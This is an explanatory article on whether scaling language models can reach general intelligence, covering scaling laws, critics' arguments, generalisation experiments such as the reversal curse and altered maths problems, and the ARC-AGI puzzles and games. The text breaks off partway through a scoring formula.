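# Limits of scaled deep learning: generalisation, world models and step-change progress

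## What is being scaled, and what the critics say is missing

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers (parameters). Training adjusts these parameters using examples. Since about 2020, the field's leading results have come from training larger networks of broadly the same design on more text, and often images, with more computing power. The resulting scaled language models are the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

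Researchers disagree about whether scaling deep learning can produce general intelligence, roughly the breadth and flexibility of a capable person. Critics hold that the models lack something that greater size will not supply, such as robust generalisation, a model of the world, planning, words tied to the things they stand for, a body, or lasting memory. Some critics also expect the missing piece to arrive abruptly. Others in the field think that existing models, inside software that lets them act, are already enough or soon will be. Assessing these claims requires knowing what companies are scaling, because they now scale several things at once.

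### From raw text to an agent

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns from text, typically trillions of tokens of it. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already includes the correct next token. Pretraining a large commercial model takes months, according to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet suit most practical uses.

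Predicting the next token well across a large part of the internet requires a good deal of information about grammar, facts and associations, and researchers agree that the network comes to encode much of this. They disagree about whether what it encodes amounts to an understanding of the world.

Developers then train the base model further, usually first on examples of instructions with good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores the outcomes, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits verifiable tasks, where a computer can easily check the result, such as writing code that must pass tests. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems,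 write code and be helpful and honest. Reinforcement learning matters for the dispute because it could in principle strengthen a method that no one ever wrote down, since it rewards success, whereas pretraining rewards resemblance to existing text.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step joins the text from which the model predicts its next token, so the model can build on its earlier steps and use more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. The line between reasoning models and other language models is blurry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering and written reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

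The last layer is ordinary software. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next. They describe the engineering as a language model plus a "harness", another word for a scaffold. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the scaffold gives the model the code and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to run the tests, the scaffold runs them and returns the error message, and the model proposes a change. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model's parameters normally stay fixed, so the agent can retain information only in its notes or in the model's input text.

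Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, similarly argues that the field's many techniques mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If this view is right, a serious gap in what pretraining provides would limit everything built on top of it. If reinforcement learning also creates abilities, a gap in the base model is much weaker evidence of a limit on the final system.

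### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that word is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If the probability were 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69. The model's loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

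A scaling law is a curve fitted to many training runs. In the description that Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, gives, loss falls predictably as developers increase the model's size, its data and its computing power, and it follows a power law. For computing power the usual form is

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computation spent on training. L0 is the floor, the loss that remains however large C becomes. The constant a sets the size of the loss above the floor, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves of this shape to models of images, video and mathematical problems. They interpret the floor as the unpredictability of the data. For example, many words can follow "I really like", and no model could reliably predict which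 one a given writer chose. On this interpretation, the loss above the floor estimates how far the model is from a perfect predictor.

More computation can pay for a bigger model or for more data, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives each its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu argues from theory and from those data that α and β are both close to 1/3. b would then be about 1/6 when developers balance growth in parameters and training tokens.

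An exponent b of 1/6 is small. Ten times the computation removes only about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes 64 times the computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats such exponents as evidence that the models scale poorly with resources, although the same graphs are commonly read as a triumph. Both descriptions fit the curve, which is dependable but requires large increases in computation for each improvement. Liu recounts that fits to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. A better architecture might raise the exponent. Liu's most optimistic estimate is 1/2, at which halving the loss above the floor would take only four times the computation.

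Scaling laws don't predict which abilities appear at which loss. Henighan and colleagues studied image models that were already close to their lowest possible loss, so making them larger barely improved their predictions. Larger models were still better at classifying images after retraining. A flattening loss curve is therefore weak evidence that ability has stopped growing.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the loss curve OpenAI published in November 2026 that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely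 from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again. For open-weight reasoning models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that capability at a constant pretraining loss rose about half as fast as the best such models advanced overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. An objection to next-token prediction alone therefore applies to only part of what the companies scale.

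### The argument most critics share

The critics differ over what is missing, but most of their arguments have the same form. X stands for the missing capacity.

1. Human-level general intelligence needs X.
2. Today's models lack X.
3. More data, computing power, reinforcement learning or scaffolding of the same kind will not supply X.

So scaling falls short of human-level general intelligence.

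Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the missing ability is predicting what an action will do to the world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that AI needs systems trained on video and other sensory data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail on problems that don't, and that they need explicit symbols and rules. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, judges systems by how efficiently they learn new skills, and gives little credit for skills that took enormous amounts of training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models generalise far worse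 than people do and that further progress would depend on new research ideas as well as scale. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate what people have written when they should learn continually from the consequences of their own actions. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that the brain runs a kind of learning algorithm that language models lack, and that discovering it could bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

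Those who expect scaling plus reinforcement learning to suffice, many of whom work at the companies that train the models, mostly dispute the third premise. They see the supposed gaps as temporary and say that more training has closed such gaps before.

The first premise deserves more attention than it gets, because its truth depends on how intelligence is defined. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compares two definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments, whereas Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A model that had practised almost everything in advance might do very well by Legg and Hutter's definition but badly by Chollet's. If the premise concerns a body or human-style memory, it also needs an argument that nothing else could do the same job.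 Van Duijn and colleagues warn of "anthropocentric bias", the habit of dismissing a capacity because a machine does not achieve it in a recognisably human way.

### What it means to lack something

"Today's models lack X" can mean three things, which differ in strength. X may be absent, so that no prompt and no amount of computation when answering produces it. X may be unreliable, so that the model shows it on some occasions and fails on others that look no harder. Or X may be hard to elicit, so that the model shows it dependably, but only after long written reasoning, many attempts or a carefully built prompt.

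A failed test is not enough to distinguish between these. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. They illustrate the problem with a story used to test children, in which Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away, and the child is asked where Maxi will look for it. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. A correct answer can be just as misleading, because the story and its solution may have been in the training data. One success on a genuinely new problem refutes the claim that a model lacks a capacity, but not the claim that the capacity is unreliable.

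The strength of the claim also affects the rest of the argument. If models lack a capacity entirely, a new method may well be needed. If they have it but it is unreliable, more training or a checking step might fix it, and if the only problem is cost, cheaper computation could solve it. The third premise is therefore easiest to defend when the capacity is absent, but a single good counterexample can overturn the claim that it is absent. The claim also needs a date, because "today's models" in 2025 were not those of December 2026.

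The claim may also be about either the bare model or the model with its scaffold. In van Duijn and colleagues' survey, the studies that look inside networks to see what they represent deal with bare models, and such evidence is mostly missing for agents carrying out tasks.

Multiplication shows how far apart the readings can be. A model that must give the product of two twelve-digit numbers at once might be right one time in fifty. If it could write out the long multiplication, it might be right 49 times in fifty, using many times the computation. Inside a scaffold that can run programs, it would write one line of code and be right every time. A critic could correctly say that the bare model cannot reliably multiply large numbers in a single answer, and a defender could correctly say that the system multiplies perfectly well. The two conflict only if one of them treats a claim about the model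 as a claim about the system, as the critic does in concluding from the bare model's failure that no system built on it will be generally intelligent. The defender's argument has a gap too, because the scaffold could supply multiplication only because people had already worked it out and built it into the computer. There may be no such tool for a capacity like learning an unfamiliar subject over several months.

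### How much counts as more of the same

The third premise makes the argument a forecast, and it has an absolute and an economic version. The absolute version says that no amount of scaling would supply X. Someone who agrees with LeCun that text leaves out most of what matters about the physical world can accept every scaling law and still hold this view, because a model at the floor L0 would be a perfect predictor of text and nothing more. The economic version requires only a small scaling exponent and a limited budget. Better algorithms could weaken it more easily than the absolute version, and the pretraining curves do not cover gains from reinforcement learning.

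The words "of the same kind" are also ambiguous. For example, critics and defenders of scaling can both claim reasoning models as support. A critic who said in 2023 that pretraining alone would never produce careful multi-step reasoning can point out that developers had to add something, and a defender can reply that they added more training of much the same network. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on which changes count as scaling, neither can be shown to be wrong. The premise as stated above counts reinforcement learning and scaffolding as scaling, which makes it harder for the critic to defend and easier to test.

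Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could still mislead. Lorica reports Pachocki's view that the algorithms for training AI could see a burst of breakthroughs as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If scaled models helped to find the missing method, scaling would have led to X indirectly. The critics would have been right about what was missing, but their diagnosis would not have helped much in predicting how long the gap would last.

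## Generalisation beyond the training data

A system generalises when it can use what it has learned from some cases to handle others. Marcus and Sutskever both centre their criticism of scaling on generalisation. But the term covers several abilities, and a model can have one without another.

Suppose a model's training problems come from a distribution, which sets how often each kind of problem appears. In-distribution generalisation means low average error on new problems from the same distribution, which is roughly what pretraining loss on unseen text measures. Out-of-distribution generalisation means low error on problems from a shifted distribution, such as legal questions for a model trained on medical ones. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recombine familiar parts. For example, a child who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can obey "jump twice" without being taught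 it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines length generalisation as the ability to apply known logical steps to larger inputs, as when a model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits can add twenty-digit numbers.

A model that has memorised answers can appear to generalise if test questions have leaked into its training data. This is a constant concern because popular tests circulate online. Researchers guard against it by changing the questions so that memorised answers are no longer correct, or by training small models from scratch on data they control.

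Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, relate error on new problems to error in training:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B·Δ + B·√(log(1/δ)/2n)

R_test is the expected loss on the new problems, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It gives only an upper limit on R_test, so a model may fail far from its training data but need not. If the old and new problems do not overlap, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B, so whether a model trained on short sums can do long ones has to be tested by experiment.

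### The case that models stay near their data

Marcus argued that the small neural networks of the 1990s did not learn rules with variables in them. One example was the identity rule, which returns its input unchanged. A network that learned the rule from even binary numbers failed on odd ones, whereas a person sees at once that the rule applies to any input.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reached a related view of language models by considering the task they are trained on, next-token prediction (also called autoregression). They reasoned that a system trained this way should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable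 one, though the procedure is identical. McCoy and colleagues also remark that it is impressive for a next-word predictor to decode such ciphers at all. In their follow-up on OpenAI's first reasoning model, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they found large improvements, but the model still did better when the answer was more probable.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever used two students of competitive programming to illustrate his unfavourable comparison of models with people. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme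 version of the first student, because companies gather every contest problem ever set and then generate more. He also suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind. That would explain why a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Pretraining might give a model the equivalent of years of practice. Sutskever replied that the student has something extra, and that pretraining has no real human counterpart. Evolution could also explain human ability. Sutskever accepted this explanation for sight and movement but doubted it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He inferred that people have a better learning method than models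 do.

The inference is suggestive, but people designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds, so skill with them may depend on much older abilities. The story of the students also conflates sample efficiency, or how little practice people need, with how reliably they apply what they have learned. A model could need a lot of practice and still apply what it learns reliably.

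### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This wording is imprecise because "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". Whales are mammals, for example, but most mammals are not whales. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem more precisely. Training presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation such as "is the parent of". The test then gives the model B and the inverse relation, "is the child of", and asks for A.

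Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities so that the facts could not already be in the models' training data. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random. Daphne Barrington, for example, became the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) models on sentences that always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. When a prompt reversed the order, the right name was no more likely to appear than a random one. The failure affects facts stored in the parameters, but models can usually reverse a sentence that is in the prompt.

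The problem seems to arise because models are trained to predict text in only one direction. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Scale does not automatically fix this. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the problem in models trained on trillions of tokens, and attributes it to the rarity of most facts, many of which may appear in the training data in only one order.

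Work from 2026 makes the failure look less fundamental but does not fully resolve it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models handled the meaning of inverse relations but failed because of word order. Training on both orders largely closed the gap. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the mix of training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks, so left-to-right prediction does not rule reversal out. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined networks that had learned to answer correctly through other remedies, and found that they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as the single two-way fact a person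 would be expected to hold. Marcus's diagnosis holds up fairly well here, at least for facts that a model must recall without help.

### Altered word problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues, a group mostly at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers, for 5,000 questions in all. Other versions added clauses that made the problem longer, or a clause that sounded relevant and changed nothing. They tested 25 models, each of which saw eight worked examples before every question. The results for four of them, in per cent correct, show the range:

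| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. In the best-known question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot genuinely reason.

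That conclusion holds only if the altered questions are no harder than the originals and the drop is larger than chance would produce. Both conditions are doubtful for the new names and numbers. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argued that the original analysis used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The altered questions also contained somewhat larger numbers, which accounted for half of those eight cases. With only 100 underlying questions, the reanalysis could easily miss a modest real effect, so it weakens the claim but does not show that the effect is zero.

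The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated that test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so new ones were generated with Opus, and accuracy dropped again. GPT-5.5 was then used to filter out clauses that were not truly irrelevant, which left 117 of 945. One rejected clause said that some basketball shots had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, within the range of chance, even for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The post concludes that the errors mostly reflected a reasonable assumption that the questioner mentioned a detail for a purpose.

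This is good evidence that ambiguity explains a large share of the drop. But if language models share a tendency to treat irrelevant details as relevant, a language model acting as judge will call those details ambiguous and remove the questions that expose the tendency. The judgement also varies between models, since GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and a second model kept 36%, though the drop vanished with either judge. The kiwi question is hard to call ambiguous, because a small kiwi still counts towards the total.

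Defenders often add that irrelevant details mislead people too. They probably do, but neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor the 2026 post gave the questions to people, so we can't tell from these tests whether GPT-4o's 63% is worse than a pupil would score on the same questions. The objection that the study tested small models is stronger. Most of the 25 were open-weight models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and extra clauses that halved the small models' scores barely lowered o1-preview's.

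A model can do worse when the wording of a question changes and still generalise. New numbers change the answer, so a model that only recalled stored answers would get almost every altered question wrong. Gemma2-9b-it got 79% right, down from 87% on the original questions. The drop is a sign that the model generalises imperfectly or that some of the original questions leaked into its training data, but most of its ability carried over to the new questions.

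### Long calculations

Multiplication tests composition and length together, because the schoolbook method breaks any product into familiar steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They represented each calculation as a graph of steps and compared the graphs with the training data. The parts of the graphs behind correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind wrong ones, which suggests that the models matched fragments from training.

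They also proved that if single-digit multiplication has a fixed probability of error above zero, and every other step is perfect, the probability of a wrong final answer approaches 1 as the numbers being multiplied grow. The proof applies equally to a person who never checks their work. Its practical importance depends on the error rate and on whether the system catches its mistakes.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most models solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but frontier models, the most capable at the time, still could not solve five-digit ones this way. The limit had risen by about one digit. Writing out the steps raises it further but uses many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports models using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens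 on one calculation.

Models show the same weakness in addition. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. The problem mostly disappeared when Gemini could run code, except when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

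The mistakes have a pattern. Bie and colleagues found that two errors, misaligning the numbers and mishandling a borderline carry, accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude's and 63% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokens hold up to three digits each. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on shorter multiplications, which they solved between 25% and 61% of the time. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity in 93% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

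These errors do not look like faulty recall. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit ones, so a lookup table quickly becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. The models appear to have learned a rough procedure that preserves the size of the answer, and sometimes whether a digit is odd or even, better than the exact digits. This goes beyond crude pattern matching but falls short of the rule that Marcus asks for.

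### New combinations of known operations

Commercial training data are secret, so Zhao and colleagues trained models on artificial data to know exactly what each model had seen. The data consist of short strings of letters, which are changed by two main operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Models of up to 3 billion parameters learned from scratch to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string, a step-by-step method called chain-of-thought reasoning.

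The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations they had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four pairings and tested them on the fourth, which applies the letter move twice. Accuracy was 0.01%. The models wrote correct steps in this test but gave wrong final answers. In another test, all the answers were correct despite wrong steps, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models showed similar trends when fine-tuned on the same material. Zhao and colleagues call the reasoning a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

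The experiment shows that a model can produce fluent reasoning steps and still give a wrong answer, and that training on a few combinations of operations does not necessarily teach a model to apply each operation separately. It is weaker evidence about frontier models. Training only on two operations and four-letter strings gives a model little basis for learning that string length can vary, whereas commercial models are trained on texts of widely varying lengths and on thousands of operations in many combinations.

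One further result fits poorly with the pessimistic reading. The models generalised quickly to the new transformations once previously unseen cases made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that success depends on having seen similar patterns, but a model that needs so small an addition must already have had most of the necessary components in usable form.

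### Is breadth a substitute for generalisation?

Very broad training makes many cases familiar to a model that would otherwise be new. Sutskever thinks this hides the model's underlying weakness at generalising, much as 10,000 hours of practice on contest problems can hide a student's lack of flexibility. Each new field needs its own data, and the weakness reappears where the data run out. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt described a similar pattern to Epoch AI. He found models strong at proving inequalities, where data are plentiful and easy to generate, and weak in algebraic geometry, where they had more knowledge than a graduate student but were much worse at reasoning with it.

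The opposing view is that learners generalise by seeing many varied examples. Someone who has seen a rule apply in a hundred settings can better tell which features of a setting are irrelevant, and a network that cannot store every case does better by finding what the cases share. The progress on multiplication fits this view because there are too many products to memorise. AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem that Bolton and colleagues mention, also fit it because no training set contained those proofs.

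Outsiders cannot measure how far a problem lies from a commercial model's training data, a difficulty that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Both sides can therefore explain away much of the evidence against them. No result could refute a critic who infers from each failure that the problem was outside the data and from each success that it was inside. The same is true of a defender who blames every failure on a poor prompt.

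The two views differ over transfer. If breadth is only a substitute for generalisation, training in one field should do little for a distant one, and the amount of training needed to cover a new field should stay roughly constant. If breadth is a form of generalisation, each field should reduce the training needed for the next. Patel raised this point with Sutskever, asking why superhuman skill in coding contests does not bring better judgement about ordinary software. On the evidence here, transfer occurs but is inconsistent. Models apply methods they have learned to new numbers and new problems, but they can fail to infer the reverse of a fact they have just learned.

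### Uneven ability

Researchers call models' mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged" because models can succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at ones people find easy. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to play noughts and crosses with a user on an online whiteboard by sending commands to the whiteboard's software, but then lost the game. Bie and colleagues contrasted models' olympiad medals with their failures at addition, and found that models sometimes add longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones.

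Jaggedness does not by itself favour either the view that models stay near their training data or the view that they generalise well beyond it. If models stay near their data, their ability should peak where training was dense and dip where it was thin. McCoy and colleagues predict more specifically that performance should dip when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. But a system that generalises well would also be uneven if its training differed from a human education, it read numbers in three-digit blocks, and it could record intermediate work only by writing out its steps. Litt points out that human mathematicians also differ widely in what they can prove, and that there are only a few leading models to compare with them.

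How models improve in their weak areas is more informative. Kirgis reports that on SimpleBench, a test of common-sense puzzles, the best models went from about half the human score to roughly human level in a year and a half. This counts against Sutskever's view if it came from general improvement, but he would expect it if developers trained on similar puzzles. Kirgis warns that companies can optimise for such tests in ways that do not carry over to other tasks. Reliability has improved more slowly. In work by Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton, newer models were much more accurate on a test of general reasoning and web search, but overall they were hardly more consistent when repeating the same task.

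## Learning a new task from little experience: the ARC-AGI tests

A good test score can come from general ability or from practice on similar problems, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) addresses this problem by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles and games to measure that efficiency. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5% of the original puzzles. By November 2026 the best model scored above 95% on all three versions of the test.

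### Intelligence as efficiency

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is

I = average over tasks of S·G / (P + E)

S is the level of skill the learner reaches on a task. G is the generalisation difficulty, or how much the situations the learner must handle differ from those it practised on. P is the useful knowledge the learner started with, and E is the useful information it gained from practice. Chollet expresses G, P and E relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over possible courses of training.

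Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task, with S = 1 and G = 0.5. If P + E is 1 for one and 5 for the other, they score 0.5 and 0.1. Sutskever's two programming students would also score differently even if they became equally good, because the one who practised less has a much smaller E. Patel's question about what that student had done beforehand concerns P.

On this view, high skill alone is therefore not evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or data. If the learner has practised every situation in the test, G and the intelligence score are both zero, however well it performs.

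Nobody can calculate I exactly for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The ARC tests try to keep P and E small. They assume only "core knowledge", such as the ideas of an object, a shape and a small number, which children typically have before the age of four, and they give the solver very little experience of each new task.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but questions whether defining intelligence this way captures everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

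Claims about efficiency also need to specify which resource they measure. Sample efficiency concerns how many examples a learner needs, action efficiency how many moves it makes in an unfamiliar environment, and computational efficiency how much calculation it does. Cost efficiency concerns how much money that calculation takes, which also depends on the price of chips and electricity. Systems that are equal on one measure can differ widely on another. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000, though both saw the same examples.

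How sample-efficient a model appears depends on whether you count its pretraining data. A commercial model may see only three examples of a puzzle, but it has already trained on trillions of tokens. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues discuss, starts with a random network for each puzzle, trains it on that puzzle alone and solves 20%. Deep learning can evidently solve some of these puzzles without pretraining on large amounts of text, though far fewer than the largest models solve.

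### A grid puzzle, worked by hand

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, typically three. One hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns each input into its output. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the correct output.

The following invented example uses 3-by-3 grids. Numbers stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell, and a slash separates rows.

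| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 / 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 |
| Pair 2 | 3 3 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 3 3 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 |
| Pair 3 | 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 |
| Test | 4 0 0 / 0 4 0 / 4 4 0 | ? |

Pair 1 fits at least three rules. The shape could slide to the right edge as a block, each cell could move right until something stops it, or the grid could flip from left to right. Sliding the block would turn the input of pair 2 into 0 3 3 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 0, so that rule is wrong. Moving each cell separately would turn the input of pair 3 into 0 0 5 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0, so that rule is wrong too. The flip fits all three pairs, so the answer is 0 0 4 / 0 4 0 / 0 4 4. Countless stranger rules also fit the three pairs, so three examples are enough only because the solver already uses the concepts of shapes, edges and mirror images.

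Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but solvers must apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest.

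### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo and a click. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The designers also left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

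One public game, cd82, shows a container and a small pattern in the top-left corner. A player might start by trying the keys and find that one turns the container and another dips it and applies paint. The player then has to notice that the container's direction determines which side gets painted, and guess that the corner pattern is the picture to reproduce. To paint a side two turns away, the player has to turn the container twice and then dip it. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of 11 people finished all six levels, and two never got past the second.

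The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent that writes rulebooks for the games, gives the score for a completed level as

e = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

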